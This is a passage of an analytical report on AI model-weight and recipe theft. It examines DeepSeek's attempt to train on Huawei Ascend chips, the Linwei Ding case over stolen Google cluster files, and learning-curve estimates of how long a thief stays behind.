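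An agent's weakness at finding the true cause of a fault may matter less in pretraining than in online services, because an operator can remove a whole group of suspect servers, as ByteDance does. If the operator has eight spares, the agent only needs to narrow the fault down to eight servers. Ordinary programs can handle the easiest cases. In *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), a simple supervisor program retries jobs after network timeouts and lost servers, and passes only real failures to the agent.

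No agent in these studies had sole charge of a months-long pretraining job on thousands of chips. But the studies suggest that a small team with good agents could now do much of the routine work that occupied several ByteDance teams in 2023. An agent with access to only one organization's data would help less with a fault like the eight-hour start.

Agents also turn some operating experience into files. The agents in *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) save successful repairs to a permanent memory, so they don't have to repeat the same diagnosis in later runs. A thief who found the memory could copy it along with the recipe.

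### Whether a thief could buy this help

Export controls are probably the largest obstacle. If a rival can't legally buy advanced chips, it usually can't get help from the manufacturer's engineers either. US rules have already cut CXMT off from some suppliers' maintenance. Such a rival would depend on a domestic supplier, as DeepSeek did when Huawei's engineers helped it with Huawei's chips. It could also try to rent a cluster abroad, perhaps through another company, but would risk losing access during a training run.

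A rival that can buy chips legally faces a much lower barrier. A provider can check a customer's identity, ownership and ability to pay, but these checks don't show where the customer got its training code. A customer using stolen code might be a well-known company with an ordinary account.

A provider could learn a fair amount about the job's size and progress by watching it. Lablup could tell from chip activity and storage traffic when the Solar Open job was training, saving or loading. The time between checkpoints changed when Upstage moved to longer documents. Each checkpoint took up about 1,300 gigabytes, or 12 to 13 bytes per model parameter. Twelve bytes per parameter is common, so an operator could have estimated the model's size without seeing any code. But a large legitimate run would look the same, and a provider that had never seen the stolen recipe would have nothing to compare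 the job with.

Confidentiality helps the thief. Contractual and confidentiality constraints prevent Lablup from releasing its records of the Solar Open run, and other customers presumably want similar protection. But asking for help is riskier than renting machines, because the thief may have to explain how its program works. The suppliers found the storage fault only after Upstage had done so. An engineer who had worked with both the victim and the thief might recognize an unusual design. A cautious thief would therefore hold back details when reporting a problem, and would get slower and worse help as a result.

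Agents reduce that risk if the thief runs them on its own machines. Sending OpenAI's agent the logs from a training run that uses a stolen OpenAI recipe would be reckless. But Nvidia (2026) has published code, which anyone can download, for the agents it uses on its own clusters. They search for faults across the chips, the network and the scheduler, and recommend what to do. They run on open models inside the customer's data center, so no outside engineer has to see the job.

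## DeepSeek and Huawei: what happens when the hardware changes

A company that can't buy Nvidia's chips has to train on another maker's, and some of what it learned on Nvidia's stops being useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this problem in 2025, when it tried to move its training to Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. It had recently trained one of the best openly available models on Nvidia hardware, so it already had general training experience.

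### DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia chips

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The loss never spiked beyond recovery, and the engineers never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint, which Meta's engineers had to do with OPT-175B.

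This record covers only the model's learning. The machines probably failed as often as anyone else's. At the rate of interruptions in Llama 3's training, a cluster of that size would have stopped about once a day.

DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. The figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It may also leave out time lost to failures. The pretraining total is exactly 14.8 trillion tokens times 180,000 chip-hours per trillion, so DeepSeek may have calculated it from a steady speed instead of recording the hours used. A thief would avoid much of the research cost, so one who had the same chips and made no mistakes could repeat the run for roughly $5.6 million.

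Much of DeepSeek's code suited only Nvidia's H800 chips. Links inside each server were about three times as fast as links between servers, so DeepSeek let each token travel to at most four servers. It set aside 20 of each chip's processing units to move data and controlled them with low-level Nvidia instructions. DeepSeek also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when it added up products of 8-bit numbers, which caused errors of nearly 2 percent in one test. Its engineers fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 additions. Someone who stole the code would get this fix, but it would be of little use on a chip with different flaws.

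### The failed attempt of 2025

Most of what is publicly known about DeepSeek's attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips comes from a Financial Times story that relied on unnamed people, *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025). Olcott and Wu reported that the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to adopt Ascend after it released its R1 model in January. The company ran into "persistent technical issues" while training the successor, R2. It returned to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running a finished model for users).

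Huawei had engineers on site, but the team could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. Another summary of the same story, Particle.news' *DeepSeek Delays R2 After Huawei Ascend Training Failures*, lists the faults as unstable hardware, slow connections between chips and immature software.

DeepSeek had planned to launch R2 in May, so it was about three months late when Olcott and Wu's story appeared in mid-August. Their sources called the Ascend trouble the main reason, but labeling the data also took longer than planned. In June, TechNode (2025) relayed a report that chief executive Liang Wenfeng was unhappy with R2's performance and that US export rules had made Nvidia's H20 chips scarce. The three-month delay is therefore a poor measure of the effect of changing chips.

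### How Huawei fitted a model to its own chips

In May 2025, the month R2 was due, Huawei published *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), which describes a 718-billion-parameter model that the company trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Huawei reported that the model performed about as well as R1. By then, Ascend chips could evidently train a model of this size, at least when their maker was running them.

Huawei began by choosing a model that suited its Ascend chips. It simulated the speed of about 10,000 possible shapes, which took far less computing than training them. When Huawei later checked the simulator against the real training run, it was fairly accurate, estimating 15.5 seconds for a step that had taken 17.2. One of the eight fastest shapes had the same number of layers, layer width and number of experts as DeepSeek-V3. The winning shape differed from that one only in its slightly wider layers,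 which were 7,680 numbers across instead of 7,168. Ascend chips are better at arithmetic than at moving data, and wider layers need more arithmetic for each number moved. In the simulations, narrower layers reduced speed by 4 to 25 percent.

Communication needed more work because, in a mixture of experts, each token has to reach the chips that hold its experts, and those are often in other servers. The usual method sends the token separately to each of its eight experts. In Huawei's two-stage method, matching chips in different servers first share their tokens, then each server passes them to the right experts over its fast internal links. With Huawei's settings, the paper's formulas imply that this cuts traffic between servers from eight units to three. DeepSeek had solved the same bottleneck by limiting each token to four servers. Knowing where to look for the bottleneck was useful on both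 kinds of chip, although the solutions differed.

Huawei rejected DualPipe, one of DeepSeek's best-known techniques, which lets chips compute while they exchange data. DualPipe keeps two copies of the model's parameters in memory, and Huawei found it still left chips idle too often. Huawei's own schedule ran 95 percent of the communication at the same time as computation. Dividing the layers more evenly among the chips also cut idle time from 19 to 10.5 percent.

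These changes, along with better use of memory and faster routines, raised model FLOPs utilization from 18.9 percent on about 4,000 chips to 30 percent on 6,000. One of the largest gains, about 16 percent, came from keeping the servers' CPUs from delaying the AI chips.

Huawei's training was still slow compared with training on Nvidia chips. At its final speed of 1.46 million tokens a second, Huawei would take 117 days to process DeepSeek-V3's training data, while DeepSeek took 54 days with a third as many chips. Huawei would therefore need more than six times as many chip-days, for a model that uses about the same number of parameters per token. Even if it had doubled its utilization to 60 percent, it would have needed three times as many chip-days, so much of the gap must come from the chips rather than a lack of skill.

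### Training on Ascend in 2026

DeepSeek previewed its next flagship models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, in April 2026. Huawei said DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of V4-Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips.

A US official had told Reuters in February that DeepSeek trained its new model on Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced chip, apparently in violation of export controls. The official also expected DeepSeek to claim that it had used Huawei's chips, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. Deccan Herald reported that the official would not explain how the government knew. Huawei and the US government each have an interest in their own account, and "part of" the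 training could mean anything from most of pretraining to a short final stage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) confirms only that DeepSeek tested its method of overlapping communication and computation on Nvidia and Huawei chips, and the speeds it gives are for inference.

The evidence about V4-Pro is better, but it concerns a less demanding job. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reports that Huawei and several Shenzhen institutions completed post-training of the finished model on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. One of those institutions, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, published *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which appears to describe the same project.

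| Model | Trained on Ascend by | Parameters | Chips | Work done on Ascend | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (May 2025) | Huawei | 718 billion | About 6,000 | All stages | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) | DeepSeek | 284 billion | Unknown | Part of training, according to Huawei | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (June 2026) | Huawei and Shenzhen institutions | 1.6 trillion | At least 1,000 | Post-training | 34.2% |

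The Shenzhen team started from an openly available recipe for training V4-Pro on Ascend and reached only 11.7 percent utilization. Communication took 52 percent of the chips' working time. The slowest calculation was a routine for training the model's new attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. It took 17 percent of computing time but spent most of that moving data, leaving the arithmetic units largely idle.

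Like Huawei, the team decided against DualPipe, partly because the job was already using up to 55 of the 64 gigabytes of memory on each chip. The team also had little to gain from DualPipe, because it hides the traffic between experts, which accounted for only 14.5 percent of communication time on these machines.

The team changed how it divided the model among the chips, merged many small operations into larger ones, and built an AI agent to rewrite the slowest routines. The agent compiles each new version, checks that its output is still correct, measures its speed, and saves successful methods. By July, utilization had reached 34.2 percent. A run that takes two months at that level would take almost six at 11.7 percent.

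DeepSeek may soon attempt full pretraining on Ascend again. In November, STAR Market Daily reported, citing unnamed industry sources, that DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Huawei's chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Training would use the newer Ascend 950 and could begin in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026).

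### Bad chips or missing experience?

Immature chips should cause trouble for everyone who uses them, while inexperience should mainly hurt newcomers. Huawei had trained a very large model on Ascend by the time DeepSeek's attempt failed, so inexperience looks like the better explanation. But Huawei's engineers were there to help DeepSeek, and they should have brought their experience with them.

Both facts make sense if the engineers knew the chips and DeepSeek knew its model, but nobody had practice with the two together. Upstage and its suppliers were in a similar position with the eight-hour start. Huawei could also design its model around its chips, while DeepSeek probably wanted to keep a design that worked. Huawei may also have kept its most reliable chips and newest software for itself.

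In the Shenzhen results, utilization nearly tripled on the same type of chip, so the low starting figure came from the software rather than the hardware. Yet immature software and missing experience are partly the same thing. Nvidia's libraries are good because thousands of engineers have found problems and put the solutions into code, and on a newer platform each team has to do more of that itself. Huawei's software was still catching up in 2026. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that a widely used program for running models offered only some of its Nvidia features on Ascend, and that these varied by version. By October, Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, considered Huawei's software mature.

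This evidence doesn't settle whether the hardware was unstable in 2025. High utilization doesn't show that a job can run to the end, and DeepSeek reportedly could not get its job to finish. Post-training on 1,000 chips is also a much easier test of reliability than months of pretraining on 10,000.

Success with V5 on Ascend would not settle the question either, because DeepSeek will have both better chips and two more years of practice. If V5 fails, inexperience will be a less convincing explanation than it was in 2025, though the Ascend 950 could still have the early faults of any new chip. The most informative case would be a company that had trained only on Nvidia hardware moving to the same Ascend chips as DeepSeek. If it succeeded at once, the main problem in 2025 was probably the platform. If it struggled while DeepSeek did well, experience with the chips must still matter.

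### How much carries over

Benkard estimated that 70 percent of experience carried over between two versions of the L-1011. That share looks far too high for a change of chips. On Wright's curve, with its 20 percent learning rate, experience must double nearly five times to cut the cost of a job to a third. If the curve applies literally, the Shenzhen team's starting recipe contained only about 4 percent of the experience it needed.

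But the team made up the difference within about three months of V4's release. It may have had a head start, since DeepSeek had given Chinese chipmakers early access. A small spillover therefore doesn't have to mean a long delay. Engineers can rewrite a slow routine in days or weeks without first training dozens of models.

A company can also make more of its experience carry over to new hardware. DeepSeek wrote most of V4's specialized routines in TileLang, a programming language less tied to one chip than the Nvidia instructions it had used for V3. In September 2026 it released Ascend support for TileLang and several of its core libraries, according to Shan and Patel. In December it also published the code it uses to run a model on Ascend for its customers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Code like this protects a developer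 that loses its chip supplier, but it is also easier for a thief to adapt.

A thief with different chips could still use the most valuable part of the recipe. The data mix does not depend on the chips, and Huawei's search suggests that a good architecture for Nvidia's chips needs only small changes for Ascend. The thief could not reuse much of the code that makes training fast, and would also have to check that the model still learns properly, because chips round numbers differently and DeepSeek's smooth training run partly depended on corrections for the H800.

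Some of that work is getting quicker. The analyst Ben Bajarin told Reuters that AI coding tools have cut the time needed to make software run well on particular hardware "from months to weeks." The tools may help less with Ascend because, as *SLAI T-Rex* points out, AI models have been trained on far less code for it than for Nvidia's chips.

Getting the code to run fast on new chips seems to take a few months. DeepSeek has taken much longer to trust those chips with pretraining a flagship model, about two years from its first attempt to the planned start of V5. It probably spent some of that time waiting for better chips, and it was in less of a hurry because it could go back to Nvidia. A thief with only Ascend chips would have to keep working on a failed run until it succeeded.

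## Google's cluster files: a theft of operating knowledge itself

A rival would face a much lower barrier if it could steal operating experience along with the recipe. It can steal whatever experience the victim has recorded in software and documents, as Google had done. In 2022 and 2023, Google engineer Linwei Ding took more than a thousand internal files about the company's AI clusters while looking for work in China. He then founded a company there to build the same kind of cluster.

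### The charges and the verdict

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) first charged him in March 2024, with four counts of stealing trade secrets. The department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) replaced it in February 2025, with seven counts of theft, one for each category of files, and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

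The jury took about three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts on January 29, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. The seven theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

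On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding was by then appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

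### Seven categories of files

The government counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages and said that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Some concerned the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip. Others concerned GPUs, the kind of chip Nvidia makes, which Google buys and installs in machines it designs. The last column of the table is a rough judgment of how much each category would help a company that had only Nvidia's chips.

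| Category | What the documents described | Use to a company with Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| TPU components | Instruction sets, protocols and specifications for the chip's four main parts | Almost none |
| TPU machines and systems | Their design, performance and operation | Little |
| TPU software | How it manages each chip, passes data between chips and assigns groups of chips to jobs | General ideas |
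| GPU machines and systems | Their design, performance and operation | Some |
| GPU software | How it passes data between chips and assigns groups of chips to jobs | A good deal |
| Network card: chip | Specifications for a chip that moves data quickly across large networks | Little without the card |
| Network card: software | Design of the networking software for the card | Little without the card |

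The two categories on TPU and GPU software are closest to operating experience. Prosecutors called Google's cluster management system, which assigns jobs to chips, the "brain" of its AI data centers. Google had been running such clusters for years, for its own models and for cloud customers, and a company that does this gradually learns which chips to keep together and which jobs to put first. Once engineers write these lessons into a design, a newcomer can read them without having run a cluster. The car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied had similarly kept its know-how in tools and procedures that a second shift could use immediately.

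However, the files probably contained less of this experience than Google's code did. The indictment lists specifications and design documents but no source code. A design document explains how the software is meant to work and usually leaves out most of the small repairs found in the code. Someone with only Google's documents would still have had to write the software, much like a reader of ByteDance's papers, though Google's documents were presumably more detailed.

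None of the seven categories mentions records of past failures or instructions for on-call engineers. Ding may still have taken some, since the indictment doesn't describe the other 1,150 or so documents.

### The argument over their value

An MIT computer science professor called by prosecutors testified that the technology was extremely valuable and not public, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. In closing, prosecutors said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. They told the jury that Google had spent more than ten years and millions of dollars on that process, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

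Ding's lawyer, Lora Krsulich, replied in her opening statement that the documents had little value on their own. She compared them to "a single puzzle piece" and said the value came from the billions of dollars Google had put into its infrastructure. She also said much of the technology was already public in Google's patents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

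Steve Novak, a chip engineer who testified for the defense, found it "very implausible" that anyone could use the 105 documents to replicate Google's system or even parts of it, but he accepted that some of the information would be valuable to competitors (Miller, 2026, *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears*). Before the trial, a second defense expert, Isaac Pflaum, had also concluded that the files were not enough to recreate Google's systems. Prosecutors tried to keep him from testifying (Miller, 2025, *Expert defends finding that Chinese national didn’t steal trade secrets from Google*).

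Both sides could be right, because a set of documents can save years of design work and still be far from enough to build the system. For a rival, the important question is how much work would remain, and neither side seems to have estimated that in months. The experts were also addressing the requirements of trade-secret law, which covers information that is secret, protected and valuable, whether or not a thief could build anything with it.

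The verdict gives only limited support to the prosecutors' view of the files. Jurors had to mark which documents they accepted as stolen trade secrets. Ding's lawyers say the jury found 97 of 112 alleged secrets unproven, which would leave 15, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026). Prosecutors had described 105 documents. A document that fails the legal test can still be useful to a copier, for instance if it failed because Google had let too many people read it.

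The defense said that more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the 105 documents. According to the indictment, Google restricted them to employees whose work related to the subject. If the defense is even partly right, a company may struggle to keep its operating experience to itself. Many people have access to this kind of knowledge because engineers write design documents for colleagues on other teams to use. A developer could restrict access more tightly, but its own staff would then have to rediscover some of what it already knew.

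### What a copier would still need

The TPU documents would have been most useful to a company that had TPUs, but Ding's first startup planned to buy Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips. The GPU documents were a better match, but they described machines that Google had designed and connected with its own network cards. A buyer of standard servers would have had to work out which parts of the design still applied. It would also have needed its own building with enough power and cooling.

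Google can also call on the people who wrote the software when it fails. Ding had worked on part of it for more than four years, so a copier would have gained some of his experience as well as the files. But he was a mid-level engineer on a platform that many teams had built.

Ding's own experience may not have carried over easily either. The Wire China, which covered the trial, describes messages from a recruiter who introduced him to six Chinese companies in 2021 and early 2022. One company, Meituan, thought he had too little experience developing GPUs. Another worried that Google's systems were so mature and tightly integrated that an employee used to them might not adapt elsewhere. These were only employers' guesses about one candidate, but they suggest that little of what people learn on Google's clusters could carry over to an ordinary one.

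The records behind a design are probably the hardest part to replace. Google's numbers, such as how many spare machines to keep, could be badly wrong for a copier whose machines failed more often. Without the records, the copier also couldn't tell which of Google's rules solved a general problem and which worked around a weakness in one generation of Google's hardware. Intel's engineers copy everything between factories for much the same reason. The files were also going out of date, since they described Google's systems as they were in 2022 and 2023.

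Conversation can close some of these gaps without leaving a file. In August 2022 the chairman of the startup that had hired Ding asked him to tell its software group about an internal Google library. Ding suggested waiting until he was back in China. When asked about confidentiality, he said that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. A rival that hires experienced engineers relies on the same distinction between documents and knowledge.

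### How far the two companies got

Neither of Ding's companies is known to have built a cluster. The first, Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, worked on ways to analyze data without exposing it and offered him the post of chief technology officer in June 2022. After ChatGPT came out that November, Ding and the chairman, Yuan Ye, drew up a plan to buy a large number of Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model.

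They tried to raise $5 million to $8 million. That would rent 10,000 chips for 10 to 17 days at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, leaving nothing for salaries. IDG Capital, Sequoia Capital China and Sinovation Ventures all declined to invest. In April 2023, a consultant passed on Sinovation's complaint that many technical points were missing and that it needed more detail on implementation to judge whether the plan was feasible. By then Ding had taken nearly all the files. He may have held back details on purpose, but the complaint also fits the view that a person can have the design documents for a system and still be unable to explain how to build it. Prosecutors, however, said that Ding took more documents when investors asked for technical detail.

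Ding left Rongshu that month and then founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to develop its own cluster management system. It had two full-time employees and a part-time one who helped with finances and marketing. MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup incubator, agreed to invest for 7 percent of the company. Its standard payment for that share was $300,000, enough to rent 10,000 chips for 15 hours.

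At the incubator's event for investors in November 2023, Ding said on a slide that fewer than ten people in the world had built or could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips, and that he was one of them. In a company document, Zhisuan promised to take Google's platform and "replicate and upgrade it." The company listed nine partners and prospective customers, several of them state-owned. But it may have had no working product to show them, since prosecutors said the demonstration video in its incubator application showed technology Google had built.

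The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024, about three months after he registered the company. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the files to anyone or opened them after storing them in his own account, though he did copy them to a personal laptop in December 2023. His lawyers later cited Judge Chhabria's finding that he never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his startup running, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). But in June, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quoted Chhabria as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant the files to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

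The case therefore establishes that a thief can take part of a company's operating experience, but not how long copying takes, because nobody tried. Zhisuan's lack of progress isn't good evidence that the barrier is high either, because the company had almost no money, no large cluster and only a few months. Chhabria called the theft itself "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. CXMT, by contrast, could afford to order a whole production line once it had Samsung's process plan. A company that already ran clusters of 10,000 chips could have got much more out of Google's files than Ding did, because it could have compared them with its own software and failure records and tried the most promising ideas within weeks.

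## Estimating how long a stolen recipe leaves a rival behind

Ding's case doesn't show how long copying takes, so an estimate has to start from what security researchers and forecasters assume about theft and from the rates of learning and forgetting that economists measured in other industries.

### What others have assumed

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing for the research organization RAND, conclude that a stolen training recipe helps only a thief with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to use it. A thief without them could still sell the recipe to someone better equipped. They chose not to estimate the impact of any particular theft.

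An estimate would need to account for how long a technique stays valuable. Some techniques give an advantage for only weeks before other developers find them too, and some for years. One study found that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a rival that takes eight months to put a stolen recipe to use will need twice as much computing power as the leader's newest recipe requires for the same performance. After 27 months, it would need about ten times as much.

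Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that secrets range from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code, and that the longer ones are harder to steal. Most recorded operating experience is in the longer ones. A thief might memorize the idea behind a new architecture, but the main parts of ByteDance's recovery software alone run to about 40,000 lines.

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) considers very small thefts. He imagines ranking a developer's information from the past month by usefulness and taking the top 10 kilobytes, which is three or four pages of text. A developer counts as secure against an attacker only if that attacker can get no more than one of those kilobytes. Dean estimates that about 1,000 people at a leading American developer have broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. He says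 stealing them takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing a finished model's parameters. By his own figures, one kilobyte compared with two terabytes a month, it takes two billion times less.

In Dean's scenario, China stays about six months behind the best American models until early 2027, when it steals one of them. His security levels measure how much information leaks, not how soon a thief could use it. A rival that stole a kilobyte of ideas would still have to acquire nearly all of its operating experience.

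Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) comes closest to estimating the delay. It concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't keep up by copying. Even a company that understood a new model's techniques on the day of its release would have to train its own model, which Epoch AI assumes would take about three months. If recipes improve at the pace that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the leader's newest recipe would by then need 23 percent less computing power than the copied one.

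Epoch AI also gives two examples of copying without theft. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with their own within months. They also had to work out the recipe, which a thief would not. But neither example is much evidence about running a very large cluster for months.

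### A formula for the delay

We can quantify the role of experience with the forgetting equation that Benkard used for Lockheed. Suppose the leader has done the same amount of training every month for long enough that its experience stock has leveled off at a value we set to 1. Each month the leader loses a share 1 − δ of that stock, so it must gain 1 − δ to keep the stock constant.

A rival that does r times as much training gains r(1 − δ) a month, and its stock moves towards r. Let θ be the share of the leader's experience that the theft gives it at the start. After t months the rival has

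E(t) = r − (r − θ)δ^t

Each month, the distance between the rival's stock and r shrinks by the factor δ. A rival that only matches the leader's pace gets closer and closer to 1 but never arrives, so the calculation needs a finish line short of that. With a finish line of 0.9, solving for t gives

t = ln[(r − θ)/(r − 0.9)] / (−ln δ)

With δ at 0.96 per month, −ln δ is 0.0408. A rival that starts with no experience and trains at the leader's pace needs ln(10)/0.0408, or 56 months, to reach 90 percent of the leader's experience. It needs 27 months if the theft gives it 70 percent at the start, which is Benkard's figure for how much experience carried over between two versions of the L-1011 aircraft. A rival that trains twice as much as the leader needs 15 months from nothing, or 4 months from 70 percent.

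Without forgetting, the leader's stock never levels off, so the formula changes. Suppose the leader has accumulated 25 months' output by the time of the theft, the level where its stock would have settled with δ at 0.96, and keeps training at the same rate. The rival then needs 25(0.9 − θ)/(r − 0.9) months to reach 90 percent of the leader's growing stock.

The table gives the months until the rival has 90 percent of the leader's experience. The top row uses the midpoint of the early estimates for the Liberty shipyards, and the 3 and 6 percent rows use Thompson's later estimates.

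| Experience lost each month | Same pace, starting from 0 | Same pace, starting from 70% | Double pace, starting from 0 | Double pace, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 5 | 3 | Under 1 |
| 6% | 37 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| 4% | 56 | 27 | 15 | 4 |
| 3% | 76 | 36 | 20 | 5 |
| None | 225 | 50 | 20 | 5 |

Economists have argued for decades over the rate of forgetting. The rate greatly affects the estimate if the rival only trains as much as the leader, but much less if the rival trains twice as much. In that case, for any rate from zero to 6 percent, a rival starting from nothing is 10 to 20 months behind, and one starting from 70 percent is 3 to 5 months behind.

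Because r measures how fast the rival learns, a rival may be able to raise it without doubling the leader's training, which seems out of reach for most. A team that investigates every failure may learn more from each server-day than the leader does.

The rival spends most of the 225 months, almost 19 years, catching up on experience that the leader gained after the theft. It would reach 90 percent of what the leader knew on the day of the theft in 22.5 months if it started from nothing, or in 5 months if it started at 70 percent. These shorter times are more relevant to repeating the model in the stolen recipe, because the leader could already train that model when the recipe was stolen.

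### From missing experience to lost time

A company with less experience can still train a model, but it uses more cluster time. On Wright's curve, a rival with a share s of the leader's experience has costs of s^β times the leader's. The table gives this multiple for the usual 20 percent learning rate, where β is −0.32, and for 35 percent, the low end of Benkard's estimates, where β is −0.62. The last column applies both rates to a training run that takes the leader 90 days.

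| Rival's experience compared with the leader's | Extra cluster time at 20% | Extra cluster time at 35% | Extra days on a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 7% | 3 to 6 |
| 70% | 12% | 25% | 11 to 22 |
| 50% | 25% | 54% | 23 to 48 |
| 10% | 110% | 318% | 99 to 286 |

Under the formula, a rival with 70 percent of the leader's experience may remain less practiced than the leader for 27 months. It can produce models throughout that time, and its first training run would end only about two or three weeks late.

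These estimates may still be too high, because they apply the learning curve to all of the cluster's time. Practice at running a cluster mainly reduces the time lost to failures, and a leader whose cluster spends 96 percent of its time on effective training loses two and a half minutes for every useful hour. If the curve applies only to those minutes, a rival with a tenth of the leader's experience loses 5 to 10 minutes per useful hour. A run with 90 days of useful work would then take the rival 98 to 106 days, compared with 94 for the leader.

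The second version seems too optimistic for a new team, judging by Meta's OPT-175B run. Effective training time in that run was 44 to 59 percent, and at that rate 90 days of useful work would take 153 to 205 days. That is two to almost four months longer than at 96 percent, and fairly close to the table's figure for a company with a tenth of the leader's experience and a 20 percent learning rate. The second version is probably more accurate for a team that already keeps its clusters above 90 percent.

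The extra cluster time can also be expressed as a lag in the recipe. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, a rival that wastes 12 percent more cluster time is as far behind as one that wastes nothing but has a recipe 1.3 months older. By this measure, a rival that needs 25 percent more is 2.6 months behind, and one that needs 110 percent more is about eight and a half.

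### Why these numbers are only illustrations

All the estimates of δ and θ, and the higher learning rate, come from the hours that workers spent building ships and aircraft. Benkard notes that the way an industry learns may affect how long its experience lasts and how well it transfers. He thinks his results were so stable partly because Lockheed hardly changed its process once production started. AI developers, by contrast, rewrite their training code in the middle of a run. Benkard also assumes that a company can gain experience only by producing, but Meta learned something about jobs on 100,000 chips from a simulation on ordinary processors.

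θ also means something different here. Benkard's θ is a flow that continues every month, while a theft hands over a starting stock once, and whatever the leader learns afterward stays with the leader. A continuing leak is much more valuable. Suppose a rival starts with nothing, matches the leader's pace and also picks up 30 percent of what the leader learns each month, about the share that chipmakers seem to have gained from one another's production. Its stock then moves towards 1.3 and reaches 0.9 in 29 months instead of 56. So a steady 30 percent leak saves about as much time as a single theft worth 70 percent. Some of that leak is legal, since engineers publish papers and change jobs.

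Nobody has measured θ, the share of a leader's experience that a stolen recipe contains. One of Dean's kilobytes would give a rival a θ close to zero. The complete training code, with its recovery software and records of past failures, might give the rival a θ above 0.7 on the same chips but much less on different ones.

Leaders grow, whereas the formula assumes they stay the same size. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train the best models grows about fivefold a year. The number of servers grows more slowly because each new generation of chips does more work. If the leader's server-days double every year, most of its experience is recent, and a rival that matches its current pace catches up sooner, in 23 months if it starts from nothing or 11 if it starts from 70 percent. Growth therefore shortens a lead in much the same way as forgetting does.

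To benefit, though, the rival must also double its own training every year. If its cluster stays the same size, it falls further behind however carefully it studies. Larger clusters also have faults that smaller ones don't, so a simple count of server-days may undervalue the recent ones.

Finally, the main limit on the rival may be computing power rather than experience. Epoch AI thinks computing power largely determines who can compete for the best model, and reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A rival that did a tenth of the leader's training would never catch up. If it started with 70 percent of the leader's experience, its stock would shrink towards 10 percent, reaching 40 percent after 17 months. This would happen even though it kept the stolen files, because files go out of date and a company that hardly uses them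 will have few people who understand them.

### Comparing the formula with what happened

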